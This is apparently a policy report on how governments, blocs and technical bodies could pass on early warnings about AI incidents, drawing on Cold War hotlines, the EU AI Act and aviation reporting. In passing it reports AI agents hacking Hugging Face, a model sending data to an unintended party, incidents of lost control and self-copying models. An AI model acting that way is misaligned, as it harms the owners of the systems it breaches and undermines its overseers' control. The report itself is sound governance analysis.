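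The Incidents at Sea agreement of 25 May 1972 responded to dangerous encounters between American and Soviet warships, which had been shadowing each other at close range and sometimes colliding, while aircraft flew low over the decks. The two navies agreed not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other's ships, to use common signals, and to exchange information about collisions through their naval attachés. Officers from both sides also met every year to review what had gone wrong. John Lehman, US navy secretary for much of the 1980s, said incidents had become far rarer than in the 1960s. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983.

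The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, agreed on 15 September 1987 and opened the following year, took over the routine messages. Staff in Washington and Moscow work around the clock and send each other notices in fixed formats, including notice of long-range missile launches at least 24 hours ahead. Under New START, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications between 2011 and early 2023. Russia then suspended its part in the treaty because of the war in Ukraine, but said it would keep announcing missile launches under an older agreement.

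In 2013 the two governments also gave the centres the job of passing on urgent messages about cyber incidents. This is the closest precedent for an AI channel, because a cyber intrusion is also hard to trace and easy to misread. In the best-known use of the cyber channel, in October 2016, the Obama administration warned Russia against interfering in the American election. The centre delivered the message, but the example is discouraging because the message was an accusation and people still argue about whether it changed anything.

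### Calls that Beijing did not take

The United States and China agreed on a hotline for their presidents in 1998 and a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008. These links have a poor record in crises. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats tried for hours to reach Chinese officials who would speak to them. Kurt Campbell, then President Biden's senior adviser on the region, said in 2021 that when Americans had tried the hotline, it had rung in an empty room for hours.

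In August 2022 China cancelled several sets of military talks to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the two defence ministers. China refused, and its defence ministry later said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere. Regular military contacts resumed only after Biden and Xi met that November.

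In each of these failures, the telephones worked, but the people beside them either lacked permission to speak or had orders not to. American officials have also described a Chinese worry that a reliable crisis line acts like a seat belt for a reckless driver, making it safer for the US military to operate close to China. On that view, China can discourage further patrols by staying silent after a collision. Beijing could apply the same reasoning to AI if it came to think that a warning line made American companies more willing to take risks.

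Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis*, a paper for the US non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before a crisis comes. The record of US-Soviet contact mostly supports them. The risk reduction centres exchanged thousands of routine messages, and the two navies met every year. Someone who sends a notice every week knows the format and who will read it, and doesn't need a minister's approval for each one. A leader who receives the first message in years has to work out both what it means and why it was sent.

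But the habit may partly have another cause. American and Soviet leaders had come close to nuclear war in 1962 and both wanted the line to work, so they might have answered it without any practice. The American and Chinese defence ministers had used their link for arranged calls before 2023, but this did not help when the United States shot down the balloon. Practice seems to help when the people doing it can reply without first asking whether relations are good enough that day. The naval meetings are the best evidence that such a routine can survive years of poor relations, though they are only one case.

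Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods could provide this kind of routine. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said cooperation might begin with limited, non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could get in the way. The two governments could also send hourly or daily test messages, as the hotline's operators did, hold exercises with invented incidents, and give notice before a company releases a powerful model for anyone to download. The Chinese and American militaries agreed in September to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". It would be worth checking whether calls on that line are answered before relying on a similar one for AI.

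### Who would hear, and who would stay silent

If the United States and China were two of the forty countries with vulnerable pumps, a call between them would not alert the other thirty-eight. Australia would also be excluded, although the model in the Medicare case entered its systems. Either power could pass a warning on, as Kosygin did in 1967, or leave this to its national AI institute, which may have agreements with institutes abroad, but nothing in the public texts obliges them to. Other pairs of states could set up their own channels, although the number of lines would grow much faster than the number of states. Excluding other states matters less for an accident between the two powers, because the rest of the world benefits if they don't start a war, even if it never learns about the call.

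Each power also has reasons to stay silent. In June 2026 Bessent said China getting ahead was America's biggest risk on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). An American official who warned Beijing about the pumps on day 26 would be telling a rival what an unreleased American model can do and which controllers to attack. Intelligence agencies on either side might prefer to keep such a flaw for their own use. Former American officials have defended the talks as a source of insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That is a good reason for Americans to attend, but Chinese officials can also read this argument and may decide to say less.

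Supporters can reply that a useful warning need not reveal much. Under the 1971 agreement, a government can report a missing or damaged warhead without revealing how the warhead works. It could likewise warn that a runaway AI agent may have reached certain networks without explaining how the agent was built. Staying silent also gains a government little once the agent is inside the other country's systems, since that country will probably notice and draw its own conclusions. This reply works for incidents that have crossed the border, but much less well for a dangerous ability that a company has noticed in its own laboratory, which the other government would never learn about unless told. Warnings about such abilities would give the most lead time. Governments are therefore more likely to use a direct channel to explain incidents than to warn of them in advance, and the channel may be most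 valuable in preventing retaliation after the first harm is done.

A government can only warn others about what it knows. Bessent told Axios that the American government's reviews of new models are voluntary. He also said that the Chinese model Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic. If so, Anthropic had evidence of the problem on its own computers, but the government most concerned was China's. A direct line between the two governments would have helped only if the company had first told Washington.

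The channel also depends on relations between the two governments when they need it. In 2026 those relations were unusually good. Trump went to Beijing in May, Xi came to Washington in September, they met again in Shenzhen in November, and they plan a fourth meeting in Miami, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). But a fragile trade truce is due to expire in January, according to Sedensky's *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026). The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not think there would be any AI talks if China were leading the race. If he is right, American interest in the channel depends on a lead that the United States could lose.

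The American and Soviet governments set up their hotline less than a year after coming close to nuclear war, so poor relations don't rule out a useful line. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a conversation with R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in unofficial US-China talks on AI and national security, makes a similar case for continuing dialogue despite the rivalry. Who runs the line may matter more than how well the two governments get along. The officials who negotiated the AI channel also negotiate tariffs and mineral exports, so either government could be tempted to suspend it as a bargaining move, much as Beijing did with military talks in 2022. A line run by technical staff with standing permission to answer would be harder to use this way, but a senior official in each government would first have to grant that permission, and neither government has said publicly that this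 has happened.

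## The case for regional blocs and coalitions of willing states

A group of states that share laws, or at least trust one another, could warn all its members at once, unlike a hotline between Washington and Beijing. It also would not need 193 governments to agree first. Members of the European Union have warned each other about dangerous food this way since 1979. If an Italian inspector finds salmonella in a shipment of chicken, every food-safety authority in the Union receives a notice. The Danish authority knows what Italy means by "contaminated" because both countries work under the same food law.

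Shared law also lets a bloc impose rules on companies, which the UN General Assembly cannot do. The EU can make reporting a condition of selling to its 450 million inhabitants, wherever a developer is based. A developer could refuse and leave, but it would give up one of the world's richest markets to avoid a small administrative burden.

A small group of states can also start before others are ready. In 1997 the G8 set up a 24-hour network of police offices to help foreign colleagues preserve electronic evidence before someone deletes it. The Council of Europe included the same idea in its 2001 cybercrime convention, which about 80 states have since joined, many of them outside Europe.

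### A report's route through the European Union

The EU's AI Act has the most developed reporting rules of any bloc, with two routes that run in opposite directions. One starts with the developer of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", roughly a frontier model that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 elementary calculations, and the European Commission can add others, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains.

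Suppose criminals use such a model to wreck the waterworks of a Portuguese city beyond repair. Once the developer learns of this, it must report what happened and possible remedies to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and "as appropriate" to national authorities. Most leading developers signed a voluntary code of practice in 2025, under which the report should set out the chain of events and any near misses that may be connected. The AI Office can then take the matter to the AI Board, where every member state has a seat, and each government can warn its own water companies. However, the Act does not appear to require the AI Office to forward such a report to all 27 governments, nor does it appear to set a deadline for doing so.

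The other route covers AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or keeps a water supply running safely. If the waterworks' own AI failed and caused the damage, its supplier would report to the Portuguese authority, which would have to notify the Commission immediately. This route is not yet in operation. In July 2026 the EU finished an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, that deferred the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, according to Brookings. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices.

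| Duty or power | Who holds it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents to the AI Office | Developers of models with systemic risk | Applies since August 2025; models already on sale then have until August 2027 |
| Demand information, test models and impose fines | The Commission | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| Send a qualified alert | The EU's scientific panel | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
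| Report serious incidents to national authorities | Suppliers of high-risk systems | In effect postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |

Both routes begin with a serious incident, so neither would have passed on the engineer's log entry from day 12 of the pump example, when the model had not yet harmed anyone. The Act's preamble also suggests that its duties do not cover purely internal use that does not affect people's rights in the EU, although dangerous behaviour often first appears in internal use. The EU can therefore require a company to report damage, but has much less power to make it share an early suspicion.

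### The qualified alert

The EU's scientific panel of independent experts can fill part of this gap because it can act before harm occurs. Under Article 90 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel* reproduces, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert". It needs only "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. This is probably the closest thing to a formal early warning in any AI law now in force.

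The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026. They include Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN's panel, and a few citizens of the United States and China. At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU and its close partners, such as Norway, and none may work for an AI provider.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. Panel members can start drafting an alert on their own initiative, but a simple majority of the panel (31 people if all 60 seats are full) must approve it. The alert then goes to the AI Office through a secure interface, with the reasons and relevant facts. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use the Commission's powers or close the alert. If it wants to act, it must first inform the AI Board, and a rapporteur and two other panel members advise on what to do.

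The Commission can respond to an alert by demanding documents from the developer and testing the model itself or appointing experts to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also classify the model as having systemic risk, which gives its developer new duties, including incident reporting.

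If a third of the panel's members agree, their rapporteur can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer. The AI Office has two weeks to handle the request and may refuse it, for instance to protect trade secrets. This right is weaker than a power to inspect, but the UN's panel has no comparable right.

In the pump example, suppose a panel member hears about the break-in on day 12 and a majority approves an alert within a week. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide, until day 33. That leaves 17 days to start repairs, but the decision only opens an investigation. If the AI Office asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start only when it has the answer. If the panel first needs documents from the developer, the delay could easily use up all 17 days.

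A qualified alert also goes to a regulator, which does not run the waterworks, so somebody would still have to write a notice telling the waterworks which controllers to disconnect. The regulation does not require the AI Office to tell the Board about an alert that it closes, so a member state might never learn that 31 experts had been worried. Sending the Board every alert on the day it arrives, marked as unconfirmed, would be an easy improvement.

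The Commission does not appear to have announced any qualified alert. Its page about the panel, updated on 5 November 2026, mentions a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which people lost control of models. Members also discussed how well humans can still monitor models and the prospect of self-improving AI. They met again on 23 November, for the first time in person, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The absence of a public alert is weak evidence either way, because the regulation does not list alerts among the papers the panel's secretariat must publish, and the power was only four months old.

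The Commission can also act without an alert. In November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Its new powers came too late for the best-known incident of the summer, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. They began days later, on 2 August, when the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit of that size could probably reproduce an attack on one type of pump controller. It would have more trouble if the panel sent three alerts in a month while routine evaluations of new models were also due.

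### The Paris Call

Outside the EU, most willing states have no shared law to rely on, so they have to begin with promises. On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (including Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI) and four civil-society groups.

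The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the list but omits one of the ten companies, Sakana AI of Japan. The wording also differs between versions. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version does not.

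The last of the declaration's three commitments concerns "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". The signatories call rapid alert systems essential for preventing a failure in one place from spreading, and they want to build on existing arrangements for cybersecurity emergencies. They would share timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures of control over AI, and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". The last phrase goes further than the EU's reporting duty, since the engineer's log entry could well count as a precursor signal. Information could pass between governments, between companies, or between the two.

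The Paris Call commits its signatories to little on sharing such information. They only "recognize the value" of improving existing arrangements and of exploring whether they need a joint mechanism and how much it should cover. They name no contact points and set no deadlines. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, observes that it contains no shared limits on risk. CeSIA's criticism holds for early warning, since a duty officer in Oslo who received a warning from OpenAI under the Paris Call would find nothing in the text about whom to call next.

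Several of the most important players also did not sign, including the United States, China, Google and Meta, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Still, a coalition that admits companies can partly make up for a missing government. Unless American law prevented it, OpenAI and Anthropic could warn Canada or Japan directly, so these governments would not have to wait for Washington to pass the warning on. The declaration also remains open to new signatories, and three more states joined within about a day. However, it requires almost nothing of them, and growth may slow if a staffed telephone line is required.

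Coalitions can overlap. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* notes that France was not among them. This was apparently the same initiative that Uuk (2026) describes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, which Finland and Norway led and another 20 countries signed. The initiative, which the EU supported, asked for an international body to monitor AI safety. Seven weeks later, Finland and Norway also signed the French declaration. Finland thus had two sets of promises to carry out alongside a binding EU law, and only the law specified who had to report to whom.

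### The G7 questionnaire

The G7's Hiroshima AI Process has a reporting procedure, though not one for emergencies. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and the OECD has run an accompanying reporting framework since February 2025. Companies fill in a questionnaire about how they find and manage risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organizations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

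The answers describe a company's general practice, such as whether it has a team for incidents, but nobody would use the questionnaire to report an incident in progress. It could still help a warning system if companies named their round-the-clock contact in it, because governments would then know whom to call. Google, which did not sign the Paris Call, has already shown that it is willing to fill in this form.

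Political interest in the framework seems modest. Brookings notes that the framework was updated in May 2026, around a meeting of the G7's digital ministers, but that the G7 leaders did not mention the process in the texts they adopted at Évian in June. The leaders did discuss sharing information about incidents there.

### Southeast Asia, Africa and Shanghai

Other groupings have done less about AI warnings. As of early December 2026, none of the three largest efforts outside the G7 and the EU appears to require anyone to report an AI incident.

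The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has voluntary guides on AI governance, and in October 2025 its leaders agreed to create an AI safety network among members. The network does not seem to have an alert procedure yet, but ASEAN has a regional computer emergency team in Singapore, through which national cybersecurity teams exchange information about threats. Members could already use it to share a warning about the pump controllers, because that is a cybersecurity problem as well as an AI problem, but they would have no obvious route for a warning about a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

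The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, adopted in July 2024, deals mainly with skills, data, infrastructure and national rules. The Union has long experience with early warning of armed conflicts. Its members agreed in 2002 to set up a Continental Early Warning System for that purpose, but the Union does not appear to have extended it to AI incidents.

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai a year later. According to Brookings, Chinese officials describe it as a platform for closer cooperation on innovation. Its eventual role in warnings is unclear. On the day it proposed the organization, China also published an action plan for global AI governance that favours sharing information about threats and building emergency response mechanisms. A warning service would fit that plan, but the organization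 has apparently not announced one.

### Beyond the border

A bloc's reports may not reach countries outside it. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with foreign regulators if an agreement protects its confidentiality, but does not require them to. In contrast, EU food law requires the Commission to inform a country outside the Union when dangerous food has already gone there. No similar rule seems to exist for dangerous AI models, although a company can deliver a model abroad faster than it can ship food.

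Even the food network has failed to give prompt warnings. In early June 2017 the Belgian food agency learned that eggs might contain fipronil, an insecticide that farmers may not use on hens, but it did not notify the rest of the network until 20 July. The eggs eventually reached more than 40 countries, some of them in Asia. Belgium was obliged to warn the other members, and its bloc had shared law, an established form and decades of practice, but it still waited about seven weeks while prosecutors investigated.

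Rival blocs may also build separate systems. By the summer of 2026, Brookings counted 24 signatories to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, while China was gathering members for its organization in Shanghai. The successful 2001 cybercrime convention is a discouraging precedent. Russia refused to join it and campaigned for a competing UN treaty, which the General Assembly adopted more than twenty years later, in December 2024. That treaty provides for its own round-the-clock network of contact points. The damage may be limited, since a police force in both networks can name the same officer as its contact for each.

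States outside every bloc would depend on goodwill. Supporters reply that these states benefit anyway, because maintaining two versions of a model costs money, so a developer that repairs it for European customers will often repair it for everyone. That is plausible for a software fix but less so for a restriction. American companies have already released some AI products later in Europe than elsewhere, and they could just as easily switch off a dangerous feature in Europe alone. The EU doesn't present its law as a substitute for wider cooperation. According to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the EU told the Geneva dialogue in July that no country can manage AI alone, and it backed the UN's scientific panel.

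The most promising reply is that separate systems can connect if they use compatible forms, as databases of software flaws already do. A US-funded programme assigns standard identifiers, called CVE numbers, to publicly known flaws. China has its own database and numbering, and the EU opened another database in 2025, but both also list the CVE numbers. An engineer in Jakarta can therefore see that three entries describe the same flaw, although the three governments have agreed on very little else.

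AI warnings could work in a similar way. The sender might use a short common form to identify the model, describe what it did, state how sure they are, and recommend a first step. Officials in Brussels could send the form to the emergency team in Singapore, which could pass it on without translating it into the terms of another legal system. Each bloc could keep its own law and its own threshold for compulsory reports. A country outside any bloc could also receive the form if it had a contact address.

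But a compatible form only helps if people send it in time. In 2017 researchers at the security company Recorded Future found that China's database was often slow to publish serious flaws that hackers were exploiting. They concluded that the country's intelligence service, which runs the database, was probably holding entries back while it considered whether to use the flaws itself. The researchers could notice the delay because of the shared numbers, but Chinese companies had still lost weeks in which they might have repaired their machines.

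## The case for leaving warning to technical bodies

Engineers who catalogue and repair software flaws seldom need diplomats to help them work across borders. On 24 November 2021, a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba told the volunteers who maintain Log4j, a free logging tool used on many millions of computers, that attackers could use it to take over a machine. The volunteers, who belonged to an American foundation, published a first repair within about two weeks without needing either government's agreement. China's industry ministry later suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

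Supporters of technical bodies want AI warnings to pass between government testing institutes, companies' safety teams and security researchers, because these people can interpret the evidence. A foreign ministry can make little of a log entry about a pump controller, but a tester can work out whether the model really broke in or the engineers set up the test badly. Companies also talk more freely to a body that cannot fine them or block their products.

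Supporters add that most warnings require no political decision. If the remedy is to repair a controller, one engineer can tell another. Diplomats are needed only when someone must decide, for instance, whether to accuse a government of an attack or ask it to stop a company's release. In the pump example, testers had reproduced the attack by day 40, and ministries then spent a week agreeing on the wording of the alert. If the testers had sent it themselves on day 40, the recipients could have started repairs on day 45 and finished on day 55, five days before the criminals found the flaw.

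### A clearing house for dangerous abilities

In June 2024, policy researchers published a detailed plan of this kind, called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, after interviewing 66 experts. A dual-use capability is an ability, such as finding flaws in software, that could cause serious harm but may also help defenders. The plan borrows from a practice in cybersecurity, where researchers report a flaw to those who can repair it before telling the public.

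The process starts with a finder, who may be a developer's own tester, a contractor, an independent researcher or a government evaluator. The finder sends a standard form to a coordinator, a small office preferably inside the US government. The law would require developers of the most capable models to report, while others could report voluntarily. Whistleblowers would have legal protection. The researchers expected between 100 and 1,000 reports a year and estimated that an office of 15 people could handle them for about $8 million.

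The coordinator sorts the reports by the type and seriousness of the danger, then passes the important ones to a working group led by an agency that knows the field. Reports about attacks on infrastructure would go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and those about nuclear weapons probably to the Department of Energy. The group checks the danger and brings in those who can reduce it, such as AI companies or firms that make DNA to order. A threat of hundreds of deaths or more would go to the President and the National Security Council. If no agency fits, as with a model that can copy itself to other machines, the coordinator tracks the danger until someone takes responsibility for it.

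The plan depends on secrecy, because defenders have time only while attackers don't know about the ability or can't get a model that has it. In the researchers' example, a company notices halfway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. CISA confirms this, and federal agencies then use the same model to find and repair weaknesses. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little.

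The engineer's log entry in the pump example would fit this process well, since the plan covers unreleased models that have harmed nobody. But the plan is designed for the United States, where most leading developers are, and does not cover reporting systems elsewhere. It lists telling other governments among the possible responses and suggests the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as one route. Other countries with vulnerable pumps would learn of the risk only if the US government chose to tell them.

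The American bodies the plan relied on have also changed. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had required developers to report some test results to the Commerce Department. CISA lost about a third of its staff that year. The US AI Safety Institute, which the researchers wanted Congress to fund as the government's main tester, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in October 2026. The latest name uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, which some experts consider more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). Congress does not appear to have created the coordinator.

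### What testers would tell each other

Even a well-run national office would have to decide what to send abroad. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considers this question for the British and American AI safety institutes, which have the most direct access to the leading companies. Thurnherr sorts types of information into three tiers, based on whether a leak could help someone build or misuse a powerful model and whether the information contains a company's secrets.

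| Tier | Example | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Definitions of an AI incident | Share with all partner institutes by default |
| "Gray Area" | Results of tests run before a model's release, shared after release | Decide case by case |
| "High Trust" | The same results, shared before release | Do not share with the whole group by default; perhaps tell a trusted ally |

The second and third examples concern the same test results and differ only in timing. Thurnherr favors waiting because a leak could help commercial and foreign rivals, and because a company whose secrets leak may stop cooperating with an institute that cannot compel it. However, most institutes would have to wait for the results that give the most lead time. In the pump example, the model is still in internal use on day 40, so the testers' findings would belong in the top tier.

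But an alert can reveal much less than a test report. Thurnherr also puts detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies in the top tier, but accepts that less detailed versions might be shared more widely. The testers could name the controller and the repair without naming the model or explaining the attack. Even that would hint to a thief where to look, so the testers would have to weigh that risk against the benefit of giving the waterworks ten more days.

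### What the International Network does

The partners Thurnherr had in mind are the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in San Francisco in November 2024. They come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) set four priorities: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries. It does not mention alerts. Members planned to share test results only "as appropriate", and the statement qualifies the other three priorities in much the same way.

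A year later the members dropped "safety" from the name. The group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) described the change as a renewed focus on the science behind testing.

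The members' main product so far is NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide to good practice that they completed around a meeting in Seoul in July. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guide helps independent testers choose suitable tests, bring out a model's full ability and produce comparable results. The Canadian institute also published advice on what testers should disclose, favouring openness about methods but not about details that could help someone attack a computer or make a weapon. The French institute advised testers who are short of time to ask first which decision a result would inform. Anyone drafting an alert could use both pieces of advice.

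Members have also tested models together. Singapore, Japan and Britain led one exercise that checked how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The UN's scientific panel has since highlighted models' weakness in this area. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists every member of the Network except the United States as a participant in the exercise.

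None of these accounts mentions passing on warnings. Institutes may warn each other privately and would have little reason to announce it, but the Network does not appear to have a procedure for doing so. Its work could still speed up warnings. In the pump example, checking took two weeks, and every government that distrusted the result might have wanted to repeat it. If testers in Nairobi and London use the same methods, the Kenyans can act on a British result straight away.

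### Pilots and banks

Aviation has a technical body that both collects reports and sends out alerts. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington in bad weather descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports in 1976.

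Pilots, controllers and mechanics use NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System to describe what went wrong. Analysts read each report within about three working days, return the part with the person's name as a receipt, and remove other identifying details before adding the account to a public database. FAA rules forbid the agency to use a report to punish the person who filed it, except when it involves a crime or an accident. The FAA can still record a violation it learns of in another way, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported the violation to NASA within ten days, did not act deliberately and has had no other violation in five years.

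People now file about 100,000 reports a year with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million since 1976. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. When analysts notice an urgent hazard, such as a confusing runway marking, they alert the FAA and, where useful, the airport or manufacturer that can remove it. NASA cannot order anyone to act. Similar systems in about a dozen other places, including China, belong to an international group that exchanges safety information, so the approach can work across political divides.

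An AI version would face two difficulties. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a rival could often guess which one a report describes, whereas NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands. Pilots also report partly to gain protection from penalties, but a company that fears no penalty for a dangerous test result gains little from immunity. The model may therefore suit individual engineers better than companies, since an AI company has many engineers and each could lose their job.

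Another method, used by banks, is to share warnings through an industry centre. In 1998 President Clinton encouraged the companies in each critical industry to set up an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), and financial firms opened theirs the next year. A bank that notices a new type of attack tells the centre's analysts, who can remove the bank's name and warn the other members. A colour label shows how far each recipient may pass the warning on, from red (named individuals only) to clear (anyone). The financial centre now has fee-paying members in more than 70 countries. They have a strong reason to contribute, because criminals who attack one bank will probably attack others.

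Such sharing depends on legal protection. A 2015 American law shields companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they exchange information about cyber threats, but Congress let it lapse for six weeks in the autumn of 2025. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses and worrying abilities. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls the forum a useful start but finds gaps in its membership and in day-to-day sharing. It recommends a dedicated centre for AI, with clear rules for sensitive information and a preference for speed over completeness.

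### How experts ranked incident sharing

Gekker and colleagues ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among all the priorities for AI security, but this ranking could be mistaken for stronger support for early warning than it provides. They interviewed five experts to draw up a first list of projects. A workshop of 14 people (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) then extended the list and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven more experts estimated the effort each project would take.

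The researchers then merged three of the projects into one priority. In the project ranked second, governments would share intelligence about threats with AI companies, so the warnings would travel in the opposite direction from those in the pump example. An ISAC for AI, the project closest to early warning, ranked seventh.

Small changes in the scores would also have altered the ranking. The researchers converted a score of 4 into 10 points and a 5 into 100 before taking averages. Because at most 14 people scored each project, one expert changing a 4 to a 5 would have raised a project's average by more than six points, enough to lift the ISAC from seventh place to at least fourth. The survey is therefore good evidence that a small group of specialists takes incident sharing seriously, though it only weakly supports the exact rank.

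The results are more helpful for deciding where to begin, since recommending protocols for reporting incidents scored about seven times as high for cost-effectiveness as creating an ISAC. Several authors work for companies that could profit from other recommendations, such as more security testing, but they disclose this and do not list incident sharing among their examples of such recommendations.

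### Where technicians need governments

Technical bodies can find a danger and describe the remedy, but they usually cannot make anyone act on a warning. If a company or waterworks ignores it, someone with authority has to step in. Supporters reply that NASA cannot compel action either, and that pilots trust it for this reason. That is a fair answer in aviation, where the FAA can order airlines to repair their aircraft after NASA passes on a warning. The European Commission has comparable powers over frontier models, but most governments do not.

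The International Network also includes the EU's AI Office, which helps enforce the AI Act and can punish companies. A company that confided in the British institute would want to know whether its report might reach the AI Office. The members could copy the FAA's rule and promise not to penalize companies based on shared reports, although the Commission may be reluctant to give up the use of evidence of a serious danger.

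Most states have no testing institute. The Network's ten members represent 35 of the UN's 193 member states, counting all 27 EU countries. Kenya is the only African member, and neither India nor China belongs. Supporters can answer that a country without an institute can still receive a warning, even if it cannot check it. More than 100 countries have computer emergency teams, many of which know each other through an international forum called FIRST. These teams could handle the pump warning, though they would help less with a model that can design a pathogen.

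Access to models is a harder problem. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) foresaw that an international safety project might struggle to get enough access. American reviews of new models are still voluntary. Companies have some reason to cooperate, because government testers can draw on classified knowledge about weapons that no company has. But a company under pressure to release a model can withdraw cooperation when a test would matter most. A law could require access and still leave the testing to a body that imposes no fines, much as the 2024 plan combined compulsory reports with a coordinator that only sorts them.

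The testers' expertise has limits too. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found no consensus on the best way to estimate the risks of advanced AI. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor valve fails, but a general-purpose model can fail in ways that nobody has listed. A tester might therefore report that a model broke into a controller in seven out of ten attempts without being able to say how likely a real attack is. That result is enough to justify a ten-day repair, but it may not be enough to justify withdrawing a model that millions of people use, and a politician then has to decide whether to withdraw it.

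Politics can also enter much earlier. In 2022 FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members after the invasion of Ukraine. CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported in September 2025 that they were easier to hijack than American ones. The US commerce secretary immediately cited the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The tests may well have been sound, but Chinese officials had little reason to read them as a neutral warning. NIST, the US standards agency that housed CAISI, has said that the centre will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions (NIST 2026).

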